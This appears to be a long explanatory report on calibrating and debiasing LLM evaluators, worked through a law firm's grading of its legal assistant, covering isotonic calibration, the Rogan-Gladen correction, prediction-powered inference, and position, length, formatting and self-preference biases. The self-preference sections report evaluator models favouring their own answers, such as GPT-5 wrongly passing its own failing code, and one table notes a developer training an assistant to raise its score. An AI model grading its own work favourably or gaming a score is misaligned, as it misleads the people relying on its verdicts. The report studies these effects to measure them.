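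A low calibration error isn't enough to make an evaluator model's confidence useful, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which verdicts to check. This is a reason to measure both calibration and how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

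Calibration on one task may also fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, adjusted the confidence of 13 evaluator models on one of eight tasks, such as maths or summarisation, then applied the adjustment to another. These transferred adjustments had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for a simpler adjustment fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. Twelve of the 13 models were small open ones, so the figures may differ for stronger models. Still, 16 labels cost little, and the firm should collect at least that many for each kind of legal question.

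### Scores that match the human scale

Isotonic regression converts an evaluator model's scores to the human scale. It assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower human grade. Suppose the model gives 20 answers each of the scores from 4 to 8, and the lawyers grade the same 100 answers:

| Evaluator model's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' average grade | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
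| Calibrated score | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

The lawyers' average score rises with the model's score, except between model scores of 5 and 6. The method pools the answers the model scored 5 or 6 and gives them all the lawyers' average for the combined group, 6.3. If that value were still out of order with a neighbouring group's, the method would pool those groups too. The calibrated scores average 6.56 overall, the same as the lawyers' scores, so they have no average bias on these answers.

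A calibration method that never reverses the order of two scores can't improve a poor ranking. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of calibrating evaluator models, and 14 of them significantly reduced the error in the scores. The median rank correlation with human grades was 0.494 both before and after calibration. Calibration can also compress the scale. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, it raised the South African medical jury's low scores, but the maximum remained 5.

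Two answers with the same raw score get the same calibrated score, even if one scored well because it was long. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) therefore offers a version of the method that also accounts for the answer's length. The method can also overfit by learning the quirks of the calibration set. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that isotonic regression did this when the scores took only a few distinct values. The firm should therefore test the calibrated scores on answers it didn't use to fit them.

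Even scores with the right average can give the wrong pass rate. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 evaluator set-ups with ratings from people who had worked in the relevant occupation. These workers rated AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits, and found 61.1% of the responses acceptable. The evaluators' pass rates for the same responses ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

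Isotonic regression reduced the average bias to almost nothing. But when Lyu and Thompson applied the pass mark of 7 to the calibrated scores, the estimated share of acceptable responses was still off by a median of 10.7 percentage points. The error remains because a calibrated score is an average. If workers gave half of a group of responses an 8 and the other half a 5, every response in the group gets 6.5 and fails, although half were acceptable.

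Calibrating the probability that a response reaches 7, instead of its expected score, reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. But a constant that ignored the evaluator did about as well, so a correct pass rate isn't evidence that the evaluator contributed anything. The best calibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variance probably comes from the workers, since each response had only one rating and people often disagree.

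### The Rogan-Gladen correction

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the firm can correct the pass rate directly. The starting point is the formula given earlier for the measured pass rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

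Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the firm's evaluator model has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and accepts 66% of the answers. The corrected rate is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36/0.6, or 60%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Chungpa Lee and colleagues, uses the same two error rates to show that the direction of the bias depends on how good the assistant is. The measured rate is too high for weaker assistants, with fewer than 75% acceptable answers, and too low for stronger ones, with more than 75%.

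The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The measured difference between two assistants is J times the true difference. If a second assistant has a true rate of 70%, the evaluator accepts 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of its answers, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 72 − 66 = 6 points.

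Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six chatbots won. The correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate at least 95% of the time. But the estimates were not very precise, with intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the lawyers' average and uses the evaluator model to adjust it. Suppose the lawyers grade 200 answers chosen at random and accept 63% of them. The evaluator model accepts 69% of the same 200 answers, but only 66% of all the assistant's answers. The sample seems to contain slightly more good answers than usual, so 63% is probably a little too high. The plain version of the method adds the whole difference between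 the evaluator's two rates:

63% + (66% − 69%) = 60%.

It doesn't matter that the evaluator is too lenient, because it is equally lenient, on average, in both groups. This is true only if the 200 answers are a random sample of the answers the firm wants to score.

The tuned version, known as PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a number that reflects how informative the evaluator is:

estimate = lawyers' rate + multiplier × (evaluator's rate on all answers − evaluator's rate on the sample).

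With unlimited verdicts from the evaluator, the best multiplier is the rate at which lawyers accept the answers it accepts, minus the rate at which they accept the answers it rejects. At a true rate of 60%, those figures are 82% and 18%, so the multiplier is 0.64 and the estimate is 63% − 0.64 × 3%, or about 61%. If the evaluator's verdicts were unrelated to the lawyers', the multiplier would be zero and the estimate would be the lawyers' average.

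### When a correction is worse than none

The methods differ greatly in how well they use the same labels. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 60%, the evaluator has the same error rates as before, and the lawyers grade 200 random answers. Also suppose the evaluator has graded so many answers that its pass rate has no sampling error.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Labels needed for the same margin without the evaluator |
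|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' labels alone | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±8.6 points | 125 |
| Plain prediction-powered estimate | ±5.8 points | 272 |
| Tuned prediction-powered estimate | ±5.3 points | 325 |

The firm would do worse with the Rogan-Gladen correction than if it ignored the evaluator and reported its lawyers' average. A typical sample has 120 acceptable answers and 80 unacceptable ones, so the firm estimates specificity from only 80 answers. A fairly ordinary chance variation, such as the evaluator rejecting 64 of them instead of the expected 56, would make specificity appear to be 0.8. The corrected rate would then be 0.46/0.7, or 66%, the same as the uncorrected rate.

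The general formula for the variance, when the evaluator's pass rate has no sampling error, is

variance = [(1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/80 + t² × a(1 − a)/120] / J²,

where t is the true rate, a is sensitivity and b is specificity. In this case it is (0.00042 + 0.00027)/0.36, or about 0.0019. Its square root is 4.4 points, and 1.96 times that is the margin of 8.6. Dividing by J² nearly triples the variance, and an evaluator with a J of 0.3 would multiply it by 11.

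The Rogan-Gladen correction also wastes information because it uses the lawyers' labels only to estimate the evaluator's errors. The share of the 200 answers that the lawyers accepted is itself a good estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference keeps that estimate and adjusts it using the evaluator's scores.

A better evaluator can make the Rogan-Gladen correction worthwhile. Lee and colleagues calculate when the correction is better than using the human labels alone, assuming unlimited model verdicts and a large calibration set. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%. If both are 90%, the correction is better when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven evaluator models they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

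The tuned estimate has the smallest margin in the table, but its advantage also depends on the evaluator. When Lyu and Thompson applied prediction-powered methods to their workers' ratings, the evaluators' scores were so weakly related to the ratings that the gains were close to zero. In their main version, the confidence intervals were wider than with human labels alone at every sample size they tested. In theory the tuned method should never do worse than human labels alone, but in practice the multiplier and the other adjustments have to be estimated from the same few labels.

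### Reusing one calibration set

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over the plain prediction-powered estimate if the firm changes its assistant and has no labels for the new one. Suppose the lawyers graded answers from an old assistant with a true rate of 60%, and the new assistant's true rate is 80%. If the evaluator's error rates stay the same, it accepts 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% of the new answers, compared with 66% of the old ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80%, which is the true rate. The plain prediction-powered estimate, with the old labels, gives 60% + (78% − 66%) = 72%, because the old answers are not a random sample of the new ones.

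Lee and colleagues argue that their correction still works when the test distribution changes, unlike several alternatives. They simulated a test set with a true rate of 50% and calibration sets with rates from 25% to 75%, and only their Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

The correction requires the evaluator to be just as likely to accept a good answer, and just as likely to reject a bad one, in both sets, though the share of good answers may differ. If the new assistant's mistakes are harder to spot and the evaluator's specificity drops to 0.5, it accepts 82% of the answers. The old correction changes this to 87%, which is further from the true rate of 80%.

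Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when two models share a calibration set. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and two evaluator models graded their answers. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew the true scores. On biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The table shows the estimated gap in points, with 95% intervals, where a minus sign puts Qwen ahead:

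| Method | Mistral Large as evaluator | Gemma 4 31B as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, one set per model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, one set per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

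The raw verdicts already had the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the mistake with Mistral Large as the evaluator. Algebra shows why it could not have helped. When both models share the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the specificity terms cancel:

corrected gap = raw gap / J.

Dividing a gap by a positive number can make it larger but cannot change which model leads. Mistral Large had a J of about 0.38 on Qwen's answers, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. Its J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, so its verdicts there were barely related to the truth. The condition that Lee and colleagues require did not hold.

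Separate calibration sets removed the confident wrong answer but made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. Only the prediction-powered estimates put the better model ahead, and they exaggerated its lead. When Fiedler doubled the number of labels, these estimates still put the lead at 13 to 14 points. Their intervals narrowed, and neither contained the true lead of 4.8 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values with its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to use a shared calibration set, but one that includes zero is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On maths questions, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 0.3 points, and neither evaluator's J differed clearly between the two models. Correcting the scores with a shared calibration set still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one evaluator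 and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

An evaluator's error rates may also differ between the systems it grades. In the solar-cell study by Han, Zhou and Yuan, Claude Opus 5.5 without the answer key accepted one system's wrong answers about four times as often as wrong answers overall. To check whether the rates have changed for a new model, the firm needs human labels for that model, which it had hoped to avoid collecting. Once it has them, it can use them in a prediction-powered estimate for that model. Reusing earlier error rates makes more sense for small updates to an assistant when several earlier versions have already shown similar rates.

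Landesberg and Narayan propose calibrating an evaluator's scores on one system, then using a few trusted grades for each new system to check whether the calibrated scores are right on average. In an experiment with five systems, the calibrated scores stayed accurate on average for three of the four new ones. The check detected that they were far too high for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful system. But the trusted grades came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap evaluator can be calibrated to an expensive one, which is easier than matching experts.

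### How many labels can an evaluator save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on any such correction. Suppose an evaluator agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives acceptable answers. Then no unbiased method can reduce the number of random human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the evaluator provides.

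The proof begins with the correlation between the evaluator's verdicts and the true ones, ρ. Dorner and colleagues show that the tuned prediction-powered estimate is the most precise unbiased estimate possible in this setting, and that it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example with 200 labels, ρ² is 0.385, so the labels are equivalent to 325 labels, or 1.63 times as many. The best evaluator in Lyu and Thompson's study had a ρ² of 0.085, which makes 200 labels equivalent to at most 219.

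If the evaluator is no more accurate than the model it judges, ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones, can't exceed one half. Suppose an assistant gives 900 acceptable answers and 100 bad ones, and the evaluator judges 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, it rejects all 100 bad answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of acceptable ones. Half of its 200 rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the evaluator. If the mistakes are split equally between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, ρ² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth only 1.25.

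High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee savings. An evaluator that accepted a random 90% of this assistant's answers would agree with the lawyers 82% of the time and get the pass rate right, but its verdicts would contain no information. Dorner and colleagues prove that the same can happen at any level of agreement short of 100%.

In the experiments, the gain mostly stayed below the twofold limit. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, adding the evaluator's verdicts to the labels was equivalent to having less than twice as many labels, except when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the evaluator, the factor sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the evaluator's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, and raised the factor slightly above two for one moderately weaker model.

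The theorem does not cover an evaluator whose job is easier than the assistant's. If the evaluator makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises from two to four. An answer key can raise it much further. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus 5.5's error rates would make each human label worth about 1.5 labels without the key and about 30 with it. Asking lawyers to write or check reference answers may therefore save more labels than any statistical correction. The limit also assumes that the firm chooses answers for labelling at random, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different groups of answers seldom changed the result much.

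### Putting bounds on the evaluator's errors

The theorem covers only unbiased methods, and a method with a small bias may have a smaller total error. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method, constrained maximum likelihood, finds the combination of true rate, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed verdicts most probable, both on the answers that people have graded and on the many that only the evaluator has. It lets the evaluator's error rates vary within bounds, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction fixes them at their measured values.

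Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the human labels, as ranges that contain each error rate with 75% probability. Bounds could also come from outside knowledge, such as earlier tests of the same evaluator. If the firm's evaluator rejected 56 of 80 bad answers and accepted 108 of 120 good ones, its specificity would have to lie between about 64% and 75%, and its sensitivity between about 86% and 92%. The bounds narrow as the number of labels increases.

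Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than that of the tuned prediction-powered estimate, an improvement similar to having 10% more labels. A second version groups the answers by the evaluator's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. Its error was up to about 30% lower than the best alternative's, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

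Bounds on the error rates add no new information when they come from the same labels as the rest of the estimate, but they still reduce random variation by limiting how far the method can move those rates to fit the data. About a quarter of the time, though, a true error rate will lie outside its range. Bounds can also be too tight. If they shrank to the measured rates themselves, and the evaluator had graded unlimited answers, the method would become the Rogan-Gladen correction and be less precise than the labels alone.

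The mathematical analysis by Shen and colleagues covers only fixed error rates, so the evidence for the practical version, which uses ranges estimated from the data, comes from experiments. They prove that assuming a wrong rate causes a bias that does not disappear as the sample grows. When most answers are acceptable, the assumed rate of false alarms on good answers matters most. A firm that took its bounds from last year's assistant could easily get this rate wrong. If it did, the unbiased methods would eventually become more accurate than the constrained one as the firm collected more labels.

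## Which biases do human and model graders show?

Evaluators test a grader for bias by changing only one feature that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first, and counting how many verdicts change. The test needs no answer key because the right verdict should be the same both times.

Suppose the law firm compares its old and new assistants on 100 questions. An evaluator model chooses between the two answers to each question, then chooses again with the order reversed. On 70 questions it picks the same answer both times (40 from the new assistant and 30 from the old). On 26 it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 4 whichever comes second. Its flip rate, the share of questions on which its choice changes with the order, is 30%. It picks the first answer in 122 of the 200 runs, or 61%, which is 11 points from an even split, so the position bias is 0.11.

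If the firm had run each comparison only once, the new assistant would have won 66% of the time with its answer always first and 44% with its answer always second. Running both orders and counting each reversal as a tie gives 55%.

The firm needs both measures. If 15 reversals had favoured the first answer and 15 the second, the flip rate would still be 30%, but the position bias would be zero. Some reversals may be ordinary inconsistency, so the firm should also repeat a few comparisons in the same order and see how often the model changes its choice.

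### Order of presentation

Order effects were large in early evaluator models. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked three models to choose between the two answers. When the order changed, GPT-4 kept its choice 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. This was a hard test, because the two answers were often about equally good. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices between news summaries when the order changed, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

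Most newer models show much less position bias. The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench had position bias scores from 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B), and 13 scored 0.05 or below. A newer model isn't always less biased, though. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.045, although GPT-5.4 ran without its built-in reasoning. Order also matters more when the better answer is hard to identify. Among 16 of the models, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

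Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias, despite a reliability of 0.992 on repeated runs. A model can be both reliable and biased if it prefers the same position on every run, as Qwen 3 8B does. A program that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and have the largest possible position bias, 0.5.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Judges Matters* that inconsistency alone can't explain a very high flip rate. If a model ignores the order of the answers and picks answer A with probability p on each run, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. The four open models in their study, all from 2024, reversed 55.4% of their choices overall, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%.

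Counting every reversal as a tie cancels the advantage of position, but it also discards any real preference on those pairs. With Gemma 2, only about a fifth of the comparisons would have a winner. Randomizing the answer order takes half as many judgments and is good enough for an overall win rate, but it leaves the individual verdicts biased.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured how much such remedies improve agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Swapping alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 percentage points. Swapping combined with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.5 points, to 69.5%. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. Some of the improvement may come from the extra ties, which count as correct whenever people also called a tie.

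### Length, formatting and tone

Longer answers are often more complete, which can teach a model to reward length itself. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding anything, then inserted the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, still favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones when it judged debates.

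Recent studies disagree about how much of this bias remains. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and it was about 0.01 or less for all 21 models. Soumik instead wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased grader scores 0. A similar test compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Five models appear in both studies. The first two columns of figures come from Norman and colleagues' tests and the last two from Soumik's:

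| Evaluator model | Position bias | Length correlation | Preference for padded answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Llama 3.3 70B has almost no length bias by one measure and the most by the other. The padded pairs are better evidence because they differ only in length, while ordinary MT-Bench answers of different lengths also differ in quality. The correlations are surprisingly low. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) found that longer MT-Bench answers tended to win with human annotators as well as with GPT-4, so a model that agrees with people should show some correlation. But with 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to ±0.28, and only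 Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro prefer padding clearly more often than chance. Length bias has probably shrunk since 2023 but not disappeared. Models that grade answers about images still have it, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length affected them more than order did.

The two studies also differ on the effect of answer order. Soumik found a position bias of 0.04 or less in all five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. But that test used two identical answers, which a model can call a tie, as the 2023 models already did. The firm will compare answers that differ, so the figures in the table are the better guide.

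The firm could control for length by measuring the win rate only among pairs of similar length, or by using the length-controlled win rate that Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, which estimates how often an assistant would win if both answers were equally long. Either method can underrate an assistant whose answers are longer because they include exceptions the client needs. Longer answers are sometimes better. When Soumik cut answers short, all five models preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. Neither method removes a preference for formatting.

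Formatting had more effect than padding on every model except Llama. Two people who judged 30 of the same formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, close to indifference. Four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Stripping the formatting from every answer before grading should remove most of this bias. If the firm's clients will see the formatted version, though, its lawyers may want readability to count, preferably as a separate criterion.

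The effect of a confident tone is harder to measure. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists confident tone among the things evaluator models reward even when the content is wrong, but describes the size of the effect only as "variable". *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) adds authoritative references and reports of a majority opinion to that list. In law, tone is difficult to test separately from content. Changing "courts may find" to "courts will find" makes the answer more confident, but it also changes the legal claim, so a good grader should change its verdict.

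Google recommends giving each criterion to a separate evaluator so that polished writing doesn't raise the marks for accuracy, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). But this may worsen another bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), models favoured their own answers slightly more when they checked one criterion at a time than when they checked all of them together.

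### Strict and lenient graders

Models can give very different grades to nearly the same material. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. Each model made 30 selections, and all ten then graded the 300 selections from 1 to 7. Claude Opus 4.7 gave other models' selections an average grade of 3.5, while Mistral Large 3 gave other models' selections an average of 6.0.

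Calibration against human scores can correct such differences on average, as it did for the South African medical jury. Rouillard and colleagues report that the second panels of physicians in that study disagreed with the first in both directions. Calibration would therefore have had much less to correct in the second panels' scores. Calibration also can't restore distinctions that a grader never made. On every criterion, at least 81% of Mistral Large 3's marks fell on two neighbouring scores.

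### Does a model favour its own answers?

A model that usually picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because its answer may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but the researchers had too little data to call this a bias. Panickssery and colleagues found stronger evidence of bias. When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, both tended to favour their own, and they can't both have written the better ones. GPT-4 also recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own work better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion.

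Later studies used questions with checkable answers to separate justified from unjustified self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time, but only because the model was rarely wrong. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

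Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because models often grade badly on questions they can't answer themselves, whoever wrote the wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced each model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the original model to choose again. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers, on average, a 65% chance of being the better answer, and other models' wrong answers about 42%. Only the difference of 23 points counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, mostly by models from 2024 or earlier, this control removed about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The remaining self-preference was often largest in the bigger models.

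The same control casts doubt on long reasoning as a proposed remedy. Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before the verdict. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped some models and made others worse.

Newer models still show some self-preference when they grade against a rubric. Pombal and colleagues turned the hidden tests of a programming benchmark into rubric items, so that software could check every verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as an unrelated model's. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It was still between 7 and 15 when the researchers compared code that was about equally hard to grade. GPT-5 may have misread some problems the same way when writing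 the code and when grading it, which would inflate its score just as favouritism would.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own medical answers over four points higher, out of 100, than a majority vote of five other models did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Some of this gap may be deserved, because several weaker models marked GPT-5's answers down heavily and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored them about two points above the majority. Llama models showed no self-preference on this benchmark, while Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points. OpenAI's GDPval evaluator may also show self-preference, since it matched experts less well when grading capable OpenAI models.

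Rouillard and colleagues tested their medical jury for self-preference and found none. Each of the three models on the jury graded diagnoses by many systems, including some from its own company. On a five-point scale, the average advantage for a model from the same company was at most 0.041 points, and the 95% intervals for all four scores included zero. The highest upper limit was 0.082, so any preference was too small to matter for most purposes. The jury could compare each diagnosis with the physicians', which leaves less room for a model's own opinion or style to affect the grade. Supplying a reference answer may therefore reduce self-preference, though the study did not test the jury without one.

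### Labels and familiar writing

Hiding the author's name helps reduce bias. Chae and colleagues showed models the same story selections, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The "own" label raised the average mark by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, whoever had made the selection. For AI-written research proposals, it raised the overall mark by only about 0.2 points out of 10, and it slightly lowered the marks for feasibility.

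Without labels, most of the apparent self-preference came from differences in quality. Kimi K2.6 marked its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other model also gave them high marks. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the graders, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That average excludes two models that gave nearly everything similar marks. Including them raised it to 0.18, but an analysis that let self-preference differ between models found no significant effect.

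The selections contained no writing by the models, so this experiment could not detect a preference for a familiar style. Awuni and colleagues tested ordinary prose. Each evaluator judged answers from its own model family, but never its own answers. The Qwen evaluator gave Qwen answers a win rate of 62.0% and other families' answers an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16 points. But the other three evaluators gave Qwen answers 54.4%, so only 7.6 points of that gap can be family bias. The Yi evaluator seemed to have no bias because Yi answers were weak, but it also gave them 7.6 points more than the other evaluators did.

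In a subset of the comparisons, adjusting for human preferences did not reduce the effect. Much of it may come from familiarity. Text from the evaluator's own model family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, and adjusting for this reduced the measured bias by 61%. Neither hiding names nor swapping the order of the answers removes this kind of preference. The models tested were older and often reversed their choices, so the figures may not hold for current ones. *Who Judges Matters* compares answers within pairs, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparison than in rubric grading. The firm can also have an unrelated model rewrite every answer in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals, but it would have to check that the rewrite kept every legal qualification.

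### Bias in human graders

Human graders get tired, and their standards can change. A lawyer grading the 400th answer may check fewer citations than on the first, or may be stricter after seeing the same mistake many times. First impressions can also anchor a grade, as when a lawyer who likes the opening paragraph reads the rest more generously. Evaluations of AI outputs seldom measure these effects, and their size in this kind of work is largely unknown.

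The firm can check for drift by repeating some early answers, unmarked, near the end of grading. Suppose a lawyer accepted 14 of 20 such answers the first time and 10 the second, with five changing to "not acceptable" and one changing the other way. The firm would need more repeats to conclude that the lawyer had grown stricter, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The experts who rescored business proposals after three months changed most of their scores, but in both directions, which looks more like inconsistency than drift.

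To test for anchoring, the firm could show half its lawyers a made-up preliminary grade and compare their verdicts with the other half's. Giving each lawyer the answers in a different random order spreads the effects of fatigue and drift evenly across the assistants, so they can be compared fairly. But tired lawyers will still grade less carefully, so the overall pass rate may be wrong.

Human graders can recognise a model by its writing even when its name is hidden, as in GDPval. They may then be grading the model's reputation. After grading, the firm can ask its lawyers to guess who wrote each answer and check whether their verdicts differ when they guess correctly.

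### Biases that survive a mixed panel

Mixing people and models in a panel dilutes only the biases they don't share, and order, length and labels can affect both. Zheng and colleagues note that order effects also occur in human decisions, and Chae and colleagues cite work by Xin Sun and colleagues (2026) on labels that sway both people and models. Order is the easiest to deal with, because each grader can see the answers in a different random order, and labels can be left off. Length is harder because every grader reads the same long answer, so a mixed panel still needs a separate check for length bias.

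Self-preference, where a model favors its own text, and strong reactions to markdown seem to be mainly problems with model graders. A mixed panel should help with both. When Pombal and colleagues combined five models from different families by majority vote, self-preference fell but did not disappear. Including accurate graders helped more than including different families. Fatigue affects only people, but a model's grading can change suddenly when its vendor updates it, as happened at MagicSchool.

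## When does the standard become circular?

A standard is circular when it depends on the thing it should test. In the simplest case, the law firm would ask its assistant to write model answers to the 1,000 questions, then grade the assistant against them. The score would be close to 100%, but it would show only that the assistant repeats itself. Most real cases are harder to spot because the dependence is partial or runs through another model. In all of these cases, agreement with the standard is weaker evidence of a correct output than it seems.

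The firm's score is produced by a chain that runs from the target judgement to the reference judgement, the evaluator model, the verdict and finally the score. Circularity can arise at any step after the first.

| Step | What happens at the firm | How a loop can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference judgement | Lawyers grade a sample of answers | A model writes some of the labels, or the lawyers ask an AI |
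| Evaluator model | A model learns to grade, and the firm tests it | Another model wrote the labels it learns from |
| Verdict | The evaluator grades the assistant's answers | Evaluator and assistant share training data or ancestry |
| Score | The firm counts acceptances | The developer trains the assistant to raise the score |

### Labels from another model

Developers often train an evaluator on labels from a stronger model, as JudgeLM's developers did with GPT-4. If they also test it on the stronger model's labels, they measure how closely it imitates that model. Suppose both models label a firm's answers as correct or incorrect, the stronger model is right on about 85% of them, and the evaluator agrees with it on 95%. Where they disagree, exactly one is right, and the firm can't tell which from the labels. The firm would see 95% agreement, but the evaluator's accuracy could be anywhere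 from 80% to 90%.

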